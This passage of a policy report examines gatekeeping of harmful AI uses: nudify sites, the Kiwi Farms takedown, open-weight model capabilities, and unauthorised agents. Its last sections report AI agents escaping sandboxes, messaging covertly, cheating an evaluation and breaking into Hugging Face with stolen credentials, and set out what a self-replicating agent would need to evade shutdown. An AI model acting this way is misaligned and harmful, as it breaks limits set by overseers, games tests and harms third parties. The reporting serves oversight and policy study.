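| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

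Search engines therefore control much more of the access to these sites than advertising does, but they hardly restricted it. A simple search on Google, Bing or Yahoo returned nudify tools on the first page, whereas all six chatbots the institute asked refused to list any. The table probably understates the importance of both search and advertising, because someone who finds a site through an advertisement and then returns ten times counts as one advertising visit and ten direct ones.

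Less is known about income. One site claims to have paid promoters over $2.6 million in commission, at rates of up to 40% of the revenue they brought in. If that is true, they generated at least $6.5 million in sales.

### Removals from the app stores

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps, but *Broken Promises*, a January 2026 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, identified 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. The group tested most of them with AI-generated pictures of women. The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in lifetime revenue, but many also made dance videos or talking avatars, so these figures greatly overstate how much people used them to undress someone in a picture.

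Apple said it had removed 28 nudify apps, and Google removed 31. Apple later restored two, according to techyes' *Nudify apps ttp report google apple app stores* (2026).

Three months later the Tech Transparency Project tried seven search terms and tested the top ten results for each. Its *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of the 46 apps tested from Apple's store and 20 of the 49 from Google's could digitally undress women or put them in scanty clothing. Both stores had also run advertisements for some of these apps. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google seven.

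Searches by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found nudify apps in March, but by June the same searches returned none. The institute did not test what other apps could do, and many apps don't advertise the function in the store. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used* found that unsafe face-swapping apps had almost 60 million downloads from Google's store. Many of the developers promoted these apps on pornography sites but kept the store descriptions tame.

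The removals also affected apps that weren't removed. In January, DreamFace and RemakeFace had produced nude images in the Tech Transparency Project's tests, but by April they produced nothing more revealing than bikinis. Another developer tightened its filters within days of hearing from the group. These companies had other business to protect, as Civitai did when it still hoped to keep its card processor, but a site that sells only fake nudes can't make the same compromise.

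There seem to be no public figures on how many people used the apps after they were removed or switched to websites. Removing an app from a store doesn't delete it from phones that already have it.

### Advertising and lawsuits

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI nudify apps, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also promised better technology for detecting such advertisements. Other advertisers continued to advertise, and Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Meta's platforms from 10 September to late in the year.

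The next year was little better. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found 11,336 advertisements between February 2026 and the summer. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them. That would be a respectable rate if the removals came early, but an advertisement that has run for a week has already reached much of its audience. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that Meta took days to remove even advertisements containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Indicator's counts include only what its reporters found, so they can't show whether the total rose or fell. Nobody seems to have measured whether CrushAI lost customers.

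San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 heavily visited nudify sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 his office said that ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. A site that is still online but blocks Californians can serve people elsewhere, as well as Californians who hide their location.

The clearest case of a supplier closing a site is MrDeepFakes, where over 650,000 users shared pornographic deepfakes. It shut down in May 2025. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) quotes the site's explanation that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that data loss prevented the site from continuing. The site did not name the provider. The lost data may have mattered as much as the lost service, since an operator with a full backup can try another host.

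### National and European bans

Britain made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, from 6 February 2026. On 1 April the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still reach 163 of the 181 nudify sites it surveyed from the UK. Only two of those properly checked that users were adults, although British rules had required age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025. A further law criminalising the supply of the tools received royal assent on 29 April, too late for the survey to show its effect.

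The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may no longer sell, provide or use AI systems for making such images in the EU. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the ban also covers services that don't take enough precautions against this use. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day of the ban on sexualized deepfakes, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too short to judge a law, but enforcement may be slow. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the authorities to enforce the AI Act 15 months after the deadline, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments.

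*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission immediately asked Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudify apps from spreading. It sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Google, Apple and Meta have staff and revenue in Europe, which many nudify sites do not. The Commission did not send the requests to Cloudflare, Vercel or payment companies.

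### Whether people used the sites less

There is no good evidence that total use has fallen. Indicator tracked ten leading sites and counted more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. That period began around the time MrDeepFakes closed and included Meta's lawsuit. Traffic to one site, Clothoff, was more than double its average for the previous winter and spring.

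Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors in a month to 34 providers of fake intimate images, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 40.1 million a month to its 181 sites in the winter of 2025–26. The larger sample could explain the entire rise. The institute's ten busiest sites had about 54 million visits a month, five times as many as Indicator's ten, probably because the institute included face-swapping and general image tools. Neither series extends past the app-store removals of 2026.

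### Kiwi Farms

The best measurements of what happens when many providers drop the same customer come from the case of Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members have harassed people and published their personal details. Some of those people killed themselves. In August 2022 a forum member sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist by falsely reporting a murder. She began a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare and other companies drop the site.

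Vu, Hutchings and Anderson had been copying the forum for years, so *No Easy Way Out* (2023) covers all 10.1 million of its public posts from 2013 to the end of 2022. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, 4.6 million posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm, and web traffic estimates from Similarweb. They compared daily activity between July and 3 September 2022, when Cloudflare withdrew, with daily activity from then until the end of December.

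| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 August | The Twitter campaign begins |
| 3 September | Cloudflare stops protecting the forum from attacks that flood a site with traffic |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian replacement, also withdraws |
| 15 September | DiamWall, the next replacement, withdraws |
| 19–26 September | The forum is completely offline |
| 27 September | The forum returns |
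| 23–29 October | The forum goes offline again after Zayo, a major network company, blocks it |
| 30 October | The forum returns and stays mostly stable |

The forum first came back 24 days after Cloudflare withdrew its service, and returned for good after 57 days. Afterwards, posts, active users and traffic were about half their earlier level. In a statistical test that ranked the days before and after the withdrawal, almost any later day had fewer posts than almost any earlier one. Including the outages in the later period exaggerates this result, but activity stayed lower after the forum recovered.

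While Kiwi Farms was offline, many members moved to its Telegram channels, then returned. Vu and colleagues found no significant move to Lolcow Farm. The publicity initially helped Kiwi Farms. Web searches for it rose sevenfold, and almost 1,500 new people posted after the disruption. For about two weeks, their posts were more than twice as toxic as usual, according to Google software that rates abusive language.

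Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to the owner's skill and determination. He controlled the forum's data and could restore the site anywhere. When protection companies refused him, he built his own protection, and he eventually hosted the forum through his own company. Meanwhile the campaigners lost interest, going from nearly 900 tweets on their busiest day to fewer than 100 a day within weeks. Vu and colleagues think a regulator with court orders would do no better, because it would take months to do what these companies did within hours or days. They think a takedown is unlikely to work unless someone arrests or otherwise stops the person who keeps rebuilding the site.

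The researchers had no data on harassment outside the forum, so nobody knows whether its victims were any safer. The case is still an unusually clear test of the two claims about exclusion. The strong claim proved false within a month, but the weak claim held, since the forum's activity stayed down by about half at least until the end of 2022.

### Several gates at once

Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Google's advertising service all dropped Kiwi Farms in 2016. Its domain registrar dropped it in 2021 but gave it 14 days to find another. None of this noticeably reduced activity on the forum. The withdrawals in 2022 had more effect, partly because they came so close together and partly because they removed protection against attacks, hosting and network routes, which, unlike advertising income, the forum needed to stay online.

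The effect of refusals depends on whether the providers meet the same need or different ones. When they all offer hosting, one willing host can undo the refusals of all the others, as in the earlier example of 50 providers. A site needs both a host and a way to collect money, so losing either completely can be enough to stop a business. Partial refusals across different needs still add up, because the operator has to solve several problems at once and loses customers in the meantime.

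Nobody seems to have tried a coordinated cutoff of nudify sites. App stores have acted and Meta has acted slowly, but the surveys show little action by search engines or infrastructure companies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue expects that a few decisions by Cloudflare, the registrar Namecheap or Google could disrupt a large share of the sites, but that lasting disruption would require coordination.

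A coordinated refusal by providers could work better against nudify sites than it did against Kiwi Farms, because the sites' operators want money and might quit if they stop making it. It could also work worse, because someone who wants a fake nude can use any site that makes one, whereas Kiwi Farms' members wanted that particular forum and waited for it. Closing half the sites might therefore just send their customers to the other half. If providers had a shared duty to refuse, as American phone companies do, their refusal would at least not depend on campaigners' attention.

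### Casual and determined users

Gates could reduce harm by discouraging most users, even if the determined ones always get past them. The best-known supporting figure comes from Kiwi Farms, where Vu and colleagues report that about 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Vu and colleagues classed the 5,159 people who had written 80% of the posts as core members and the other 52,430 as casual, then counted how many posted again after 3 September 2022. But these groups include everyone who had posted since 2013, and many casual users must have lost interest years before Cloudflare acted. Casual users also wrote only 20% of the posts, so if that share still held in 2022, core members must also have posted much less for the forum to lose half its posts. They do cite Thomas and Wahedi, who found that removing hate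 organisations made peripheral members engage less with hateful content.

The behavior of Grok's users offers a hint about nudify users. In January 2026, after a public outcry, X restricted the chatbot's ability to undress people in photographs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found about 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them from late December to 11 January. About 33,000 were from February and 15,000 from March. Many people evidently stopped asking once it no longer worked, though some would have lost interest anyway and others may have gone to nudify sites.

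How much gates reduce harm depends on how much of it determined users cause. In an invented example, 900 casual and 100 determined people want fake nudes, and each gate stops half the casual users who reach it but none of the determined ones. After three gates, about 213 of the 1,000 remain. If each casual user who gets through targets one person and each determined user targets five, the number of victims falls by 56%. If each determined user targets 50 people, it falls by only 13%.

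Casual users may do a large share of the harm. Indicator traces the spread of cases in schools to 2023, when it became possible to make a fake nude with only an internet connection and one photograph. A boy who would upload a classmate's picture to a website might not learn to install an image model on his own computer.

But the example assumes that casual users who are turned away give up, when some of them ask a determined user instead. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the message board 4chan, mostly made with open-weight models. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies, although those studies looked at dedicated platforms and model collections. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 43% of the posts it collected from one 4chan board were explicit requests for nudification.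 The people who fulfil these requests, called "wizards" by others, often do it for admiration.

Requesting an image from a stranger is slower than using an app and exposes the request to other people, so it would probably replace only part of the lost app use. Surveys of victims could show how much. Lakatos cites one by Save the Children in Spain, in which one in five young people said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were minors. Researchers could measure the harm, wherever the images came from, by surveying new groups of Spanish teenagers before and after the EU ban and asking each group about the past year.

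## Open-weight models and private deployment

The people who make fake nudes for others on 4chan mostly use open-weight models, so they have no account for an AI company to close. The same is true of anyone who downloads a language model and runs it privately. A downloaded model is a file on the user's disk, and it works the same after its registration is revoked.

How much open-weight models weaken an AI model register depends on how good they are and who can afford to run them. A user who can download a model nearly as good as Claude loses little when Anthropic closes their account.

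### What a developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, points out that a developer who publishes the weights loses these options permanently. The developer no longer receives prompts to run a classifier on and has no user accounts to compare. Users can also copy the file and pass it on, and a European Commission order to withdraw the model under Article 93 would not remove those copies.

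A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove it. Anthropic altered a copy of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026. The altered copy refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

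Some open models will help with hacking without being altered. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused to help in ten tasks that involved writing working attack code. CAISI had downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and run them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not have seen or stopped the tests.

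### How far open models lag behind

Cutting an actor off from hosted models is more effective if the best open-weight model is much worse. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had been four months behind the best models of any kind since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind did not score significantly higher on an index that combines many benchmarks. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled results. If the open model has to have the higher score, the estimated lag grows to six months.

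Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Closed companies also hold back some of their best models, so the figures don't include them.

In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, looking only at hacking. It tested the models on 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the long attack, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

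The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The newest closed models in the comparison are from February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, and its results don't show how soon an open model will make the same gains.

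On 16 October, Epoch published a newer estimate for hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

| Estimate | Published | Models and skills compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open model each day, general ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
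| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't show whether the gap in hacking is widening or narrowing, because each organisation used its own tests.

Results from single tests of recent models vary much more. In a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected customers, so judging by this test, the restriction kept this level of ability from others for only months. But Anthropic has a reason to stress the danger, because it competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

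The security company Irregular obtained a more modest result. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, still the best result the company had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test on flaws planted in open-source code, the model used memorized code in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same. Scores on familiar code may therefore exaggerate what the model can do against unfamiliar systems.

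Another security company, A Security, built new web applications for its test so that models could not rely on memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported in November that GLM-5.3 found 86% of the planted flaws per run and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93%. They matched or beat five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the test included none from Anthropic. The-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reported that in a test by the company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks in simulated corporate networks, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners.

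Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse in the joint British and American tests described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. However, an excluded hacker needs only one good open model, so the ability of the best open model matters more than the average across open models.

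Half a year is a reasonable planning estimate of how long restricting a hosted model keeps its hacking skills from people who can run the best open models. Any delay by officials shortens that period. If they suspend a model two months after its release and an open model matches it six months after that release, the suspension protects people for four months.

### Hadfield's assumption about size

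Hadfield says that open-weight models do not currently count as frontier models because they are "considerably smaller than GPT4". This is still true if size is measured by training compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, while DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro (46% of GPT-4's total) and Moonshot used 28% of GPT-4's total for Kimi K2.5. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of parameters, so nobody outside the company can compare the models by parameter count with certainty.

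A model's size has become a poor guide to its ability. On Epoch's index, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6. That is slightly above GPT-5's 150, though well within the margin of error. Developers now get much more out of each calculation, and some have also distilled better models. A register that set its threshold at the computing power used to train GPT-4 would exempt open models that are far more capable than GPT-4.

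Hadfield expects the threshold to change and accepts that smaller models may turn out to need regulation. Her definition of the frontier also depends on what officials already understand, and they may learn little from an open model that matches a six-month-old closed one. But abilities they understand can still be dangerous once nobody can withdraw them. A register could address this by requiring developers to register models of any size before publishing the weights, and by basing the threshold on test results.

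### The hardware a user needs

A model generally runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in the processors' memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, but users can compress it to 8 or 4 bits.

| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each | 80 GB processors needed at 4 bits |
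|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 1 |
| 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | 7 |

The model in the last row is roughly the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 models. Its weights fit on seven processors with only 35 GB to spare, but it also needs working memory, which grows with conversation length and the number of simultaneous users. A standard server with eight of these processors leaves 115 GB for working memory. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which reduces computation but not memory use, because any parameter may be needed for the next word.

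Compression can make a model worse, though moderate compression seems to do little harm. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks.

A lone user with a good gaming card has perhaps 24 or 32 GB of memory. That is enough for the 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but the 70-billion one needs two cards or a computer with unusually large shared memory. Such a user is also further behind the frontier than the estimates above suggest. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer cards matched the frontier within a year. A hobbyist may therefore be up to a year behind, compared with about half a year for someone with a server.

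A criminal group can rent the server. If each processor costs $3 an hour (an invented but plausible price), eight cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a continuous month. The Cambodian romance scammers, whose own records suggested they took in thousands of dollars a day, could easily have afforded that, though they probably didn't need such a large model. A company can also rent, or it can buy a server for a few hundred thousand dollars and keep it in its own building, where no cloud company can switch it off.

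Many users of open models buy access from a company that hosts them, because this is cheaper than running the models privately. UK AISI calculated that one of its long simulated attacks would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who uses a model for an hour a week would leave a rented server idle most of the time. Hosting companies can see prompts and close accounts, so a register could bind them. But any of them can offer the same model, so a user refused by one can try another, as in the earlier example of 50 providers.

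### Removing model files

A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a file to stop new downloads from that site, but copies already downloaded remain. In 2025, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford University counted almost 35,000 downloadable models that imitate real people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, an average of more than 400 downloads per model. Some of these were repeat downloads, but deleting a typical file would still have left many private copies. When Civitai deleted such models, users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face.

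A large language model is only a little harder to move than those small add-ons to image models. The 525 GB file in the table takes about 70 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and about 12 hours at a tenth of that speed.

Hosting sites also carry language models already altered to refuse less. The researcher Bahrad Sokhansanj examined more than 8,000 such listings in 2025. When he tested a sample, the altered models complied with about 80% of unsafe requests and the originals with about 19%. A small share of uploaders accounted for most of the downloads, so Hugging Face could probably make altered models much less convenient to obtain by removing a few prolific accounts. Casual users might then give up, as many of Grok's users seem to have done, but determined users could find a copy elsewhere or alter the original themselves.

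### Identity checks at cloud companies

Anyone who wants to run a trillion-parameter model has to buy or rent a server. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

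The proposal rested on two presidential orders. The identity checks relied on one from 2021, and the reporting duty relied on a later one, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not seem to have issued a final rule on either requirement, so American cloud companies still largely decide for themselves how closely to check their customers.

Even a final rule would have had gaps. The reporting duty covered training, which takes thousands of processors for a large model. Running the finished model takes eight. A customer who rents eight processors looks like many ordinary businesses, and cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run. The identity checks would have applied to orders of any size, but only to foreigners, and they could not have bound cloud companies based abroad. Resellers and front companies would have been as much of a problem as they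 are for Anthropic.

Verifying cloud customers' identities would be most useful after an attack. If investigators trace the attack to a rented server, the cloud company can close the account within minutes and tell them who paid. The attacker still has the model but has to find another host and pass another identity check. This makes cloud companies a better target for regulation than model-hosting sites, since closing an account stops a running model.

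### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have got many through. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. The same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the restricted chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

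If the median estimate is right, the chips smuggled in one year would fill 17,500 eight-chip servers, each able to run a trillion-parameter model. Chip controls therefore can't keep a Chinese company, or even a modest criminal group, from running the open models that already exist. They may still slow the development of better models, which takes far more chips. Anthropic argues that limiting chips also limits distillation, because a company needs chips to train on the responses it has collected from another model. If so, the controls help preserve the lag.

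Some proposals would build the off-switch into hardware. Under the registration system described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking an agent's registration can trigger a hardware stop on a device. This could work where removing files fails, but only on devices built to accept the command, and people already own many that aren't. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges a similar problem with agents, which is that the system's benefits rise with the share of agents registered, and that share falls for as long as people can deploy agents without registering them.

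### Private use inside a firm

An ordinary business can also fall outside the duty to verify without hiding anything. Hadfield places the duty on companies that buy models or model services. A business that downloads an open-weight model and uses it only for its own work has bought nothing and has no supplier who could be told to cut it off. Hadfield asks whether such a business should have to check the register anyway, and says that depends on the risks of open-weight models.

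The case for requiring businesses to check a model's registration is that suspending the registration could then stop most of them from using the model. A business has an address, assets and employees who might report it, so most would comply. Checking the register when downloading a model and every week afterwards would cost very little.

Enforcing the rule would be harder. In the notation used earlier, a business weighs its gain against an expected penalty *rF*, where *r* is the chance that the authority finds out. That chance is small when no outsider can see which model the business uses, so the authority would need large fines, audits or informants. Many internal uses are also harmless. A firm that sorts invoices with a suspended model poses little danger to anyone, unless the model might act against the firm.

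A law could instead require the check when the system starts to act outside the firm. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents present valid registration before taking economically significant actions and that the businesses dealing with them verify it. The firm could then let a downloaded model draft its letters without registering it, but would have to register an agent that ordered supplies. Businesses that failed to verify registration could share liability for any harm, and unregistered agents could be shut out of legitimate finance. A narrower version would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

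This depends on other businesses noticing the agent, and they often won't. If the agent pays a supplier from the firm's account, the bank sees an ordinary payment by a customer whose identity it checked years ago. If the agent reads websites, some operators may block it as a bot, but they won't know which model it runs on. A customer who buys the firm's software can test it for faults and sue if it causes damage, but can't tell what wrote it. Existing checks therefore make it fairly easy to hold a known firm responsible for harm, but they are almost useless for discovering that it used a revoked model.

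### The argument over restricting open weights

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so governments could try to stop developers from publishing dangerous ones. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". American policy has so far not restricted open models. A voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber risks but reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

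Restricting open models would have drawbacks. UK AISI, which takes the risks seriously, points out that users can run these models without sending their data to anyone, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change. Some safety research, including some of the institute's own, needs access to the weights. Open models also put downward pressure on prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

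Private copies of open models defeat revocation, but they also protect legitimate users from arbitrary or mistaken exclusion. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for two weeks in June, every customer lost access. A hospital or newspaper that runs its own copy of an open model doesn't depend on a foreign company's account rules or on the US Commerce Department.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI considers this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. He is probably right about hospitals, since many are slow to update their software. But attackers who have downloaded a model will keep it, so withholding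 it from defenders after its release would only make matters worse.

Most of the companies in this argument have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic lose business to open models, and Hugging Face exists largely to distribute them.

The most practical objection to restrictions on publishing weights is that a country can impose them only on its own developers. The strongest open models in these tests come from Chinese companies, so an American ban would hurt American researchers and start-ups while GLM-5.3 remained available. Limiting the Chinese models would require an agreement with China or voluntary restraint by the companies.

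Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks, and had at first given access only to selected security partners. The weights were public by 1 October, so the delay lasted at most about seven weeks after that report. Software companies can use such a delay to fix flaws, but they also have to get the fixes to their users. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

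## AI agents acting without anyone's authorisation

People who run open-weight models privately still direct them, but AI agents can also go beyond their instructions. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and at a British government institute did so and targeted real people and organisations. An agent with no operator would be a harder problem, because nobody could be told to switch it off.

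### What an agent would need to keep running

To keep running outside its operator's control, an agent would need computing power, money, an identity that providers accept, and a copy of a capable model.

| Need | Main gate | How an agent might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies' identity and payment checks | Breaking into other people's machines |
| Money | Banks, card networks and regulated exchanges | Earning or stealing cryptocurrency |
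| An identity | Know-your-customer checks and any future register of agents | Using someone else's credentials |
| A capable model | The developer's security, if the model is closed | Downloading an open-weight model |

Computing power is the most important of these because an agent stops at once without it. The model is probably the easiest to get, since the best open-weight models are free and only about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. But an agent that couldn't copy its own model would have to hand its work to a different one, which might not continue it.

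Some agents already have access to money because their users gave it to them. The UK's AI Security Institute studied over 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). It found that a growing share of those published between December 2024 and July 2025 let agents carry out transactions as well as read data.

### Tests of the component skills

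AISI tests these skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks related to self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other machines. In some tasks, the agent has to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud company. AISI tracked results on 11 of the tasks, which cover obtaining a model's weights, gaining access to computers, copying the model onto them and keeping that access.

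On AISI's self-replication tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded over 60% of the time. The best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI's report gives no separate score for passing identity checks, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often an agent would pass a bank's checks.

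The tasks are simplified, and AISI warns that success on them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting. A real agent would also have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. In December 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to manage this, and it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

An agent that must complete four steps, with a 60% chance of completing each, succeeds only about 13% of the time if the steps are independent and it gets one try at each. The true figure would have been lower because the models were weakest at the later steps. But even a low success rate poses a risk if there are many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%.

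### Why scattered copies could be hard to stop

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an early analysis of "rogue replication" in 2024, raising the concern that agents running in many places could be hard to shut down. If a company closes one copy's account, the others keep running, and any of them may be able to start a replacement.

How hard this would be depends on how quickly providers find the copies and what each copy costs. Suppose every copy rents an eight-processor server at the invented price used earlier, $24 an hour or about $4,000 a week. If cloud companies close half the copies each week, each survivor has to start one more to keep the number steady, so it needs about $8,000 for the next week's rent on both. If they close 90%, each survivor has to start nine more and needs about $40,000. Better detection could therefore make the agents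 run out of money even if cloud companies never found them all.

This calculation assumes that copies rent their machines, pay in advance, and lose any money held by a copy that is shut down. An agent that breaks into other people's servers pays no rent, so limiting its access to banks or cryptocurrency would do little to stop it.

The debate is no longer only about copies of a single agent. Hadfield and colleagues worry about AIs with no human principal, and OpenAI warns about groups of agents that share discoveries and build on one another's work, so that stopping one doesn't undo what the others have learned. OpenAI bases this warning on what its own agents did in July.

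### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and put the agents in sandboxes, computing environments intended to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release was responsible for most of the attack, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

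*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how AI agents behaved during six days at OpenAI. The agents could download software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network. They began leaving messages for one another there and exploited unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the store as a message board, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

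The agents targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host the solutions to the evaluation. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Most agents already had the right answer to their task but believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

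The agents found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and used them to get into Hugging Face. They then exploited flaws in its systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers, collect more credentials and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts.

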